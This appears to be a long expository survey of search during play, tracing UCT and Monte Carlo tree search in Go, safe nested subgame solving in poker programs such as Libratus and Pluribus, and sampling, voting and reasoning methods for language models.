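Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. The program has tried move A 60 times with a mean of 0.55 and move B 40 times with a mean of 0.50.

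| Move | Visits | Mean | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.277 | 0.827 |
| B | 40 | 0.50 | 0.339 | 0.839 |

The program tries B next, although A has done better so far. If that playout loses, B's score falls to 0.823 and the program returns to A. If it wins, B's score rises to 0.848 and the program visits B again. With c set to 0.5, the program would have chosen A instead.

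The same rule corrects the misleading average when White has one winning reply and 19 losing ones. If every playout gives the true result and c is 1, after 1,000 visits UCT has tried each losing reply six times and the winning reply 886 times. Black's average has fallen from 95 per cent to about 11 and keeps falling towards zero. The best reply gradually dominates the average, so the program never has to pick out the highest of many noisy estimates. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with unlimited playouts, the values converge to those of minimax.

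"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" tested UCT on two problems other than Go. The first was a set of artificial two-player games in which every move has a random number and the total along the path decides the winner. The number of playouts UCT needed grew with depth at about the same rate as the amount of search alpha-beta needed. The second was a sailing problem, in which a boat has to cross a grid as quickly as possible while the wind changes at random. UCT needed far fewer samples there than the competing methods.

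### MoGo and the shrinking handicap

Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang brought UCT to Go with their program MoGo, also in 2006. After each move in a playout, the program first looked for a way to save its own threatened stones, then for a nearby move that matched a simple pattern, then for a capture, and played at random only if it found none of these.

With 3,000 playouts per move on the small board, the UCT version won 24 per cent of its games against GNU Go. Gelly and Silver then reused Brügmann's shortcut in a method called rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which keeps an all-moves-as-first average for every position in the tree. The program relies on that rough average while it has little other evidence, and shifts to the ordinary average as visits accumulate. RAVE raised the winning rate to between 50 and 60 per cent, and adding built-in knowledge about promising moves raised it to 69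 per cent. With ten minutes per game and further tuning, MoGo won 97 per cent of its games.

The table follows Bouzy, Gelly and Silver, and Schaeffer and colleagues for the years up to 2014. The later results are those of DeepMind's AlphaGo.

| Date | Program | Board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Crazy Stone | 9×9 | won the Computer Olympiad |
| 2007 | MoGo | 19×19 | won the Computer Olympiad, reached 2 kyu online |
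| 2008 | MoGo | 19×19 | beat a professional with 9 handicap stones |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | 19×19 | beat a professional with 8 stones, then 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | 19×19 | beat a professional with 6 stones |
| August 2009 | Fuego | 9×9 | beat Chou Chun-hsun, a top professional, with no handicap |
| by 2014 | Crazy Stone | 19×19 | beat a top professional with 4 stones |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | 19×19 | beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 with no handicap |
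| March 2016 | AlphaGo | 19×19 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 with no handicap |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | 19×19 | beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 with no handicap |

Coulom's doubt about the full board did not last long. GNU Go won the full-board Olympiad in 2006, and MoGo won it the next year. The programs also improved steadily with more computation. Gelly and Silver found that each doubling added about 100 points to MoGo's rating on a 13-by-13 board. By 2010 all three medallists in the full-board Olympiad used Monte Carlo tree search, the general name for methods of this kind, and traditional programs such as Many Faces of Go had adopted it. Bouzy wrote in his slides that the results would have been unbelievable ten years earlier.

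Monte Carlo tree search spread quickly to other fields. In the general game playing competition, programs must play an unfamiliar game given only its rules. They can't rely on an evaluation function written for one game, but they can use playouts, which need only the rules. By 2014 virtually all the entrants used some form of Monte Carlo tree search. Gelly and Silver also list successes in the board games Hex and Havannah, in planning with incomplete information, and in generating natural language phrases.

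In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress in Go had slowed. They rated the best full-board programs as strong amateurs and expected programs to eventually match human grand masters by combining random playouts with "a dash of knowledge". Fifteen months later, AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo got its knowledge of Go from neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). A policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from games by strong human players, estimated how likely such a player was to choose each move. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from positions in games AlphaGo's networks played against themselves.

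The tree search used both networks. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. It also replaced UCT's bonus with one that depends on the policy network:

bonus of move j = c × P_j × √n / (1 + n_j)

P_j is the probability that the policy network gives to the move. After 100 visits, with c equal to 1, an untried move has a bonus of 4.0 if its probability is 40 per cent and 0.1 if its probability is 1 per cent. UCT would try every move once before repeating any, but AlphaGo could leave most moves untried, which made its search selective in the way Shannon had wanted for chess. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

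*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and random play. It used one network for both moves and values, and no playouts. During training, the program chose each move with a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation was one pass down the tree, ending with the network's estimate. The program then adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner. The improved network strengthened the next search, which in turn produced better training examples.

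After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Its designers also trained a larger version for 40 days and measured its rating with search, at five seconds a move, and without search, when it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | 3,055 |
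| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, early 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion. Search added 2,130 rating points. By the standard rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search, though nobody has tested the formula over such a large gap. Search contributed even more than this comparison shows, because the network had learned its moves from search results.

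### Where UCT fails

The proof that UCT converges does not establish how long convergence takes. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed a tree in which it can take an extremely long time. At each turn the player can stop and collect a reward, or continue. With ten turns, stopping at the first pays 0.9, and each later stop pays 0.1 less. Continuing to the end pays 1.

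Early samples make continuing look worse than stopping, so UCT rarely continues. The number of times it tries a move that looks worse is roughly proportional to the logarithm of its total visits to the position. Ignoring constants, UCT must visit a position about e^10, or 22,000, times to try such a move ten times. If reaching that position also takes a move that looks worse, UCT must visit the position before it about e^22,000 times. Each further move of this kind adds another exponential. Full-width search would find the best path in this ten-turn tree almost immediately.

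Real games seldom look like this, but chess contains a milder form of the problem. Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied it in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). They defined a trap as a move after which the opponent can force a win within a few turns. Traps turned out to be common in chess, even in games between grandmasters, but unlikely in Go. UCT often missed them because most of the opponent's replies were harmless, which kept the move's average score high. It also spent much of its search on lines far deeper than the trap, while minimax found the trap by checking every reply.

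Go also has tactical dangers. Most of Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came from long forced sequences that it missed, and its wins came from stronger whole-board play. But a local mistake in Go usually loses some points or a group, whereas in chess it can end the game. Brügmann had not expected his method to be useful for chess.

UCT programs were weak at chess partly because they scored positions using random playouts. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero, had won 28 games against Stockfish, drawn 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that the match gave Stockfish little memory and a fixed minute per move, so the score may exaggerate the difference. Still, a tree search guided by a good network could evidently play chess at the highest level.

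### Slow computers or a missing rule

Computers became much faster in the thirteen years between Gobble and Crazy Stone. Gobble took about a minute to run several hundred playouts on Brügmann's home computer, while Oleg ran 10,000 a second in 2003. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, some of it due to better programming.

Faster computers alone were not enough, however. Oleg was more than 30 points behind GNU Go, and a tenfold increase in playouts beyond 10,000 gained it only about three points. By 2003 computers were fast enough for a useful tree search. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried a small one that year, but they spread their playouts over every reply and then relied on the noisiest estimates. Coulom ran Crazy Stone on an ordinary desktop computer in 2006. Most of that three-year delay was due to the lack of a rule for choosing where to run playouts and how to combine their results.

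Combining random playouts with tree search might have made a difference much earlier. Brügmann reported that his program Gobble took a few seconds to run several hundred playouts on a workstation, or roughly 100 a second. At that speed, the 3,000 playouts per move with which MoGo won 69 per cent of its games against GNU Go would have taken about half a minute. A small-board program as good as the best traditional ones may therefore have been possible in 1993. This is a rough estimate, because MoGo's playouts took more computation than Gobble's and its tree needed memory.

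Developing such a program would have been much harder than running it. Gelly and Silver played 2,300 games to test each setting of RAVE. At 30 moves per game and half a minute per move, one test would have taken Brügmann's workstation more than three weeks. He had considered keeping separate statistics for sequences of moves but put it off because he could not run enough games. Slow hardware therefore delayed the tree search partly by making it seem not worth trying. On the full board, where playouts are longer and the tree is far wider, researchers would have had to wait longer for faster computers even with the right rule.

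## Search during play in poker, 2015 to 2019

By 2015 the strongest Go programs all searched during play, but the strongest poker programs did nearly all their computing before the first hand. Their designers had good reason for this, because ordinary tree search can make a program play worse in a game with hidden cards. In 2017 the program Libratus overcame this problem and beat four leading professionals at two-player poker.

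### Why hidden cards break tree search

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. In the no-limit form, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player no-limit version has about 10^161 decision points and became the standard test for poker programs.

A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a bet in poker depends on how often the player makes it with other hands. A bluff, for example, is more likely to work if the player rarely bluffs.

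*Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Noam Brown, illustrates the problem using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to throw rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against a player who does this, every reply earns zero on average.

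Suppose a program looks one move ahead and scores each of its throws by that average. Rock, paper and scissors all score zero, so the scores give the program no basis for choosing one mix over another. It might throw rock 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each. An opponent who notices can throw paper every time and win 0.6 points a round. These zero scores were correct only while the program kept to the 40-40-20 mix.

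### Computing the strategy in advance

Researchers therefore tried to work out a strategy for the whole game at once. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is always a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy will at least break even in the long run if the players alternate seats. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it would lose to a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Poker researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player has to make before seeing any cards.

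Poker programs usually approach an equilibrium by counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, starting at random, and after each hand works out what its other options would have earned. If it won $50 and a different bet would have won $100, it adds 50 to that bet's "regret". In later hands it chooses actions with high regret more often. Over many hands, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

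In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used this kind of method to essentially solve the limit form of the two-player game, which fixes the bet sizes and has about 10^13 decision points. The no-limit form was far too large to solve this way. Programmers shrank it by rounding bets to a few sizes, so that a $101 bet might be treated as $100, and by sorting similar hands into groups, called buckets, that the program plays identically. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush might share a bucket. They then solved the smaller game and used the solution, called a blueprint, to play the full game.

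A larger blueprint needs less rounding. Research groups played their programs against each other at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and Brown (2026) writes in *RL for LLMs* that it turned into "a competition of scaling models". TwinMind's *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a summary of Brown's TED talk, describes the same routine of training larger models for longer on more data.

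The competition was also a poor test of exploitability because the programs did not adapt to one another. Brown and Sandholm (2017) say in their *Science* paper on Libratus that deleting a blueprint's rarely used actions helps against such opponents but makes the program more predictable and so easier to exploit.

### Claudico and the players who stopped to think

Brown was then a doctoral student under Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. Their group won the 2014 competition, and in 2015 it challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands against a new program, Claudico, which lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands.

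Noam Brown said in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Claudico had played against itself for months, but did not try to improve on what it had already worked out during the match. The professionals also had strong intuitions, but they might think for as long as five minutes in a difficult spot. Brown suspected that the program lacked this extra thinking during play, and he set out to measure how much difference it would make. He said the gains from larger precomputed strategies were "dwarfed by the benefit that we got from search".

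The match alone could not have shown this, because the professionals could also adapt to Claudico's habits, and a better blueprint might have narrowed the gap. Later experiments gave stronger evidence. Brown told The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* that the path to success became clear to him in early 2016. He and Sandholm posted a first version of their search paper that year, which is consistent with his account.

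The field was less uniform than his account suggests. In 2003, Billings and colleagues published a method for solving part of a poker game separately, and Gilpin and Sandholm used one during play in 2006. Ganzfried and Sandholm published another for large games in 2015. But all these methods assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint until the part being solved.

### How a search can be safe

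*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show what is wrong with that assumption. Alice flips a coin and looks at it without showing Bob. She can sell it, which earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. If she plays instead, Bob can guess how the coin landed or forfeit. Alice loses $1 if he guesses right and wins $1 if he guesses wrong or forfeits.

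Suppose the blueprint has Alice play three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. If Bob trusts it when he searches, he calculates that 60 per cent of the coins she plays are heads, so his best guess is always heads. Alice can then sell all her heads and play all her tails, averaging 75 cents a game. If Bob had followed his own poor blueprint without searching, she could have averaged only 50 cents.

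| Bob's strategy when Alice plays | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Forfeits | The most Alice can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | $0.50 |
| Naive search | 100% | 0% | 0% | $0.75 |
| Safe search | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | $0.375 |
| Best possible | 25% | 75% | 0% | $0.00 |

A safe search protects Bob whatever Alice does. Under the blueprint, playing is worth nothing to her with heads and 50 cents with tails. Bob looks for a new strategy that gives her no more than these amounts, and the version in the table lowers both as far as it can. Alice can still average 37.5 cents, which is less than before.

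The best strategy lies outside those limits because it makes playing heads worth 50 cents to Alice. This doesn't harm Bob, since she could have had 50 cents by selling. Brown and Sandholm improved the search by taking such alternatives into account. If an opponent could hold a certain hand only by making a mistake earlier, the search can let the opponent win back up to the amount the mistake lost with that hand, and concentrate on the hands the opponent is more likely to have.

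In poker, the search works like this:

1. Take the shared cards and the bets so far as given, and consider every private hand that either player might hold. (There are 1,326 possible two-card hands before any shared cards appear.)
2. Use the blueprint to estimate what each of the opponent's hands is worth from here on.
3. Set up a modified game in which the opponent, after seeing a hand, can either take that amount at once or play on.
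4. Solve this game by regret minimisation, with much finer distinctions between hands than the blueprint made. A strategy that is too generous to some hand does badly, because the opponent will play on with it.
5. If the opponent then bets an amount that the solution did not include, add that exact bet and solve the rest of the hand again.

The last step makes the search "nested". Earlier programs rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest size in their precomputed strategy, so they might respond to a $150 bet as if it were $100. In a test on a smaller poker game, the leading rounding method had an exploitability of 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 119 for the best nested search.

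The version of safe search that worked best could still raise exploitability. The original guarantee used upper limits on what the opponent's hands were worth, which led to overly cautious play. Brown and Sandholm used estimates instead and proved that, under certain conditions, errors in the estimates raise exploitability by at most twice the largest error. Naive search was often good. In one version of a two-round game it beat every safe method, but in another it raised exploitability from 41 to 397. Libratus used naive search once in each hand, on first reaching the third betting round, and switched to safe search after that.

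Burch, Johanson and Bowling published the first safe search method in 2014, mainly as a way to save memory. A program could store a few values for each part of the game and reconstruct the strategy when needed. Moravčík and colleagues published a stronger version in 2016. According to Brown and Sandholm, nobody used these methods in competition because they lost to naive search head to head. Safe search became a way to beat professionals about three years after the 2014 paper.

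### Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus

Libratus played mostly from its blueprint in the first two betting rounds and searched from the third round on. According to Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, it also varied its bet sizes slightly from hand to hand, which made it harder to play against. Each night it worked out replies to the bet sizes that its opponents had used most and its blueprint covered worst.

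In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared $200,000 in prize money, divided according to how well each did. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished ahead of each player. Brown and Sandholm reported a statistical significance of 99.98 per cent. Training took 3 million processor-core hours and cost about $100,000, and the program ran on 1,200 cores during play.

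Its designers had not been at all sure of winning. Brown told The Transcript Desk that they could not afford to hire professionals for practice matches, and that luck plays such a large part in poker that they had no good estimate of the program's win rate even against older programs. Shortly before the match, they let the program bet ten times the pot, but did not expect it to. When it did, Brown thought this might be a fault until he saw how long the professionals took to respond.

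Libratus also had a bigger blueprint than its predecessors, so the match does not show how much of the improvement came from search. Brown and Sandholm's tests against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 competition, are better evidence.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −0.8 ± 1.5 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | +1.8 ± 2.1 |
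| Nested search, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +5.9 ± 2.8 |
| Nested search as used in the match | +6.3 ± 2.8 |

Despite all the computing time spent on it, the blueprint alone was not clearly better than the previous champion, Baby Tartanian8. Adding search gained about seven big blinds per 100 hands. By comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the 2016 competition by only 1.2 and 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

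At about the same time, Moravčík and colleagues developed a similar method, continual re-solving, for their program DeepStack. In the early rounds DeepStack looked only part of the way ahead and used a neural network to estimate the rest. This let it search from the start of a hand, which would have taken Libratus too much computation. DeepStack beat professionals in matches over the internet. Brown and Sandholm, whose own program was a rival, objected that these players did not specialise in the two-player game and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating earlier programs head to head. Their *Science* paper says that the DeepStack team worked "independently and concurrently", but a footnote in the search paper says that DeepStack came after their study.

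*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* calls nested solving the key breakthrough behind Libratus and describes a way to do it with much less computation. The program stops searching after a few moves and evaluates the stopping point against several ways the opponent might continue, rather than giving it a single value. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it would record rock's payoffs as 0 against rock, −1 against paper and +2 against scissors. From these values, it can work out that throwing rock too often would let the opponent gain by throwing paper.

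In June 2019 Brown's next program, Pluribus, used a search of this kind in six-player no-limit hold'em. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days against 15 top professionals, five at a time, and won with a significance of more than 95 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even, so the evidence for Pluribus is its results rather than a proof. According to Brown's slides, it cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores. Programs in 2015 therefore probably lacked search because researchers had no method that was both sound and needed little computation, not because computers were too slow.

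### Twenty seconds and a factor of 100,000

Brown has said that letting a poker program search for about 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. His 2026 slides show the comparison as a graph for "a medium-sized poker game" and cite the 2017 search paper as its source.

In that paper, Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in three cut-down versions of hold'em. Two ended after the betting on the first three shared cards, and one continued to the fourth. For each game, they solved blueprints that grouped the hands in the last round into different numbers of buckets, and tested them with and without search. The table shows their smallest blueprint with and without the best search, and their largest blueprint without search.

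| Game | 200 buckets, no search | 200 buckets, with search | Largest blueprint, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shared cards, fewer bet options | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) |
| Three shared cards, more bet options | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) |
| Four shared cards | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) |

In the first two games, adding search improved play slightly less than multiplying the number of buckets by 150. A 100,000-fold increase is impossible in those games, because starting from 200 buckets, an increase of about 6,400-fold would already give every hand its own bucket.

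In the game with four shared cards, going from 200 buckets to 20,000 roughly halved exploitability, while search cut it to a sixth. If each further hundredfold increase in buckets halved exploitability again, matching search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets as the smallest blueprint had. This is the same order of magnitude as Brown's figure, but nobody built a blueprint of that size. The estimate is also probably too high. With about 276,000 times as many buckets, every hand would have its own and the errors from grouping hands would disappear, so exploitability must fall faster at some point before that.

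The factor of 100,000 appears to be an extrapolation from one small game. The tables don't give search times, so they can't confirm the 20 seconds. "Larger model" means a table with more groups of cards, not a larger neural network. Exploitability measures losses to a perfect opponent, whereas a human opponent may never find the weaknesses that a bigger blueprint would remove. The notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, another interview with Brown, equate extra thinking with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in size, without tying the figure to a particular game. The measured sixfold drop in exploitability from the same blueprint is impressive even without the larger number.

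The total computation search needs also depends on how often a program searches. A twenty-second search on all 1,200 of Libratus's cores takes less than seven core-hours. One such search for each of the 120,000 hands in the match would take 800,000 core-hours, more than a quarter of what training took.

### An exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search over a range of settings. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved copies at different stages of training. The copies for the 9-by-9 board then played with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

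For each tenfold cut in training compute, a program could reach the same rating by using about 15 times as much compute to search during play. This surprised Jones, who had assumed that compute during play was much "cheaper" than training compute and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. On reflection, he attributed this to search having to deal with only one position at a time.

At Jones's rate, matching 100,000 times as much training would take about 760,000 times as much search. But his largest tree was only 512 times the size of his smallest, enough to match about a 200-fold difference in training, so his results neither support nor contradict Brown's figure. Hex also has no hidden information, and Jones measured playing strength by rating, not exploitability. His experiment shows that training and search compute could be traded for each other at a steady rate, whereas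 the poker experiments compared one kind of search with none.

Brown saw early on that this might matter for language models. In a podcast with Imbue (2023), he pointed out that researchers were putting increasing computation into training while "the inference cost is still fixed". He told Latent Space that he had nevertheless been "convinced incorrectly that the reasoning paradigm would take a long time to figure out", while Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, thought it might not be so hard.

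## Search over the outputs of language models, 2020 to 2026

For their first few years, large language models did nearly all their computing in training, much like a poker program playing from a precomputed blueprint. Users normally took the first answer. The same models turned out to do far better when they wrote out their reasoning, or when someone had them answer many times and picked the best attempt.

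### One answer out of a great many

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

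A model trained only to predict the next word also defines a search space of every answer it could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish and have almost no probability under the model. But on a hard question, many sensible answers may each have a small probability, and only some of them are right.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, does not always produce the most probable answer. In an example adapted from Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a model can give three answers, each two tokens long: "ab" with a probability of 40 per cent, and "ba" and "bb" with 30 per cent each. Greedy decoding starts with "b", because the two answers that begin with "b" have a combined probability of 60 per cent, and so produces an answer with a probability of only 30 per cent. Sampling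 instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so each run can give a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens.

A test that takes one answer per question can hardly distinguish a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries from one that never succeeds. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

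1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula works for a single question but not for the average of a whole test, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each question in half the test and a 0.1 per cent chance on the rest, an average of about 5 per cent. If every question had that average chance, 100 tries at each would solve 99 per cent of them. With the actual chances, 100 tries solve nearly all the easier half and a tenth of the harder half, or 55 per cent of the test.

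The gap is much larger in real tests. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competitive programming problems, with 10,000 tries at each. It solved 0.02 per cent of the problems with one try and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard, the formula would give 86 per cent. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the cause is the many problems with success rates close to zero. Extra tries reduce the chance of failure on each problem exponentially, but the average improves much more slowly because of the hardest problems.

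### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI released GPT-3 to its first outside users in 2020. By July, some of them had noticed that it failed at simple arithmetic when asked for the answer directly, but often got the right answer when they set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. Some of these users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

In an example from *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user asks GPT-3 how to add up the items in a list recursively and tells it that the answer has two steps. Finding suitable prompts took persistence, and one reply under the post reads, "I almost quit several times." Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, described a tidier version in *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*. Its programmers gave GPT-3 examples with a line labelled "reason" between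 the input and the output, and GPT-3 then wrote its own reason before each new answer. Larger models could handle more steps than smaller ones.

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues published systematic tests in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples that gave only answers, but after the worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

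In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." The table gives scores from their paper. GSM8K and MultiArith are sets of arithmetic word problems, PaLM 540B is a Google model, and text-davinci-002 is a descendant of GPT-3.

| Model and test | Method | Direct answer | With steps |
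|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | eight worked examples | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | one added sentence | 12.5% | 43.0% |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | one added sentence | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | one added sentence | 17.7% | 78.7% |

Neither method changed the models. Step-by-step prompting makes a single attempt much more likely to succeed, but it isn't a search, because it produces only one answer and doesn't compare it with others.

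The gain from writing out reasoning might have come only from the extra computation that more tokens require. To test this, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering. This worked no better than answering directly, and neither did writing the reasoning after the answer, so the models were apparently using the written steps. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on common-sense questions.

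About eighteen months passed between the first user reports and Wei and colleagues' paper. Enthusiasts shared the reports widely in the meantime, but each described a single conversation, so they didn't show how often the trick failed. The 2022 scores don't measure exactly what people missed in 2020, because text-davinci-002 was trained on data from as late as June 2021.

### Choosing among many answers

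When a model writes out its reasoning, separate runs can reach the same answer by different routes. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. Kojima and colleagues report that voting raised PaLM 540B's GSM8K score from 56.9 to 74.4 per cent when the prompt included worked examples, and from 43.0 to 70.1 per cent when it instead included the sentence "Let's think step by step". Voting also raised the score of Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific and mathematical text, from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

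The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other single answer, even if it gets less than half the total. If it comes up 30 per cent of the time and ten wrong answers come up 7 per cent each, it wins nearly every large vote. But if one wrong answer comes up 40 per cent of the time, the right one nearly always loses, and taking more samples makes that more certain. Random playouts in Go had the same weakness.

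The other approach is best-of-N, in which a checker scores N answers and the program keeps the best. The checker may be exact, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to judge answers. By 2021, a version of this with a trained checker had already raised a fine-tuned GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 33 to 55 per cent.

*Large Language Monkeys* measured how the results of both approaches change with the number of samples. For each of 128 MATH problems, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They define coverage as the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

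| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Best result from voting or a reward model | 40.5% | 41.4% |

The accuracy of both voting and the reward model levelled off before 100 samples. Almost every problem had a right answer among its 10,000 samples, but these methods selected one for fewer than half of the problems. Voting picks the most common answer, so it cannot find a rare right one. A reward model could in principle, but a larger collection also contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. This is probably the same difficulty Go programmers had when they picked the highest of many noisy estimates.

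The MATH scoring ignores the reasoning, so a right final answer can be a lucky guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found that the reasoning was sound in over 90 per cent, even on problems that the model seldom got right. They did not repeat this check for MATH or for the weakest models. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, solved 0.27 per cent of MATH problems with one try and 57 per cent with 10,000 tries, and I suspect many of those correct answers were guesses.

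With an exact checker, coverage becomes performance. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bug reports from software projects, with tests that a correct repair must pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, repaired 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one try and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-try system at the time managed 43 per cent. Five tries were enough to beat single tries by two more expensive models that used the same software tools:

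| Model | Tries per bug | Bugs repaired | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |

The comparison favours repeated sampling, because the same tests both selected the successful repairs and graded them. A programmer with a new bug would often have to write suitable tests first. Some tests were also unreliable. In 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could pass or fail the same repair on different runs. Of 122 competitive programming problems, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

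Coverage often rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold, which resembles the steady trade-off between training and search that Jones found in Hex. Brown and colleagues describe most of their curves with the formula coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b), where a and b are numbers fitted to each model and task. They report that it fits less exactly than the laws for training compute, and poorly for some tasks. For the same total computation, many samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave higher coverage on MATH than fewer samples from the 70-billion-parameter version. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always gave higher coverage for the same computation.

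### Long reasoning as a trained skill

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first model with published parameters to match it. OpenAI later released o3 and built similar reasoning into GPT-5. Models learn to reason this way mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which they practise on problems whose answers a program can check.

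Training repeats a simple cycle. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the checker gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. In the common version called GRPO, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation:

adjustment = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

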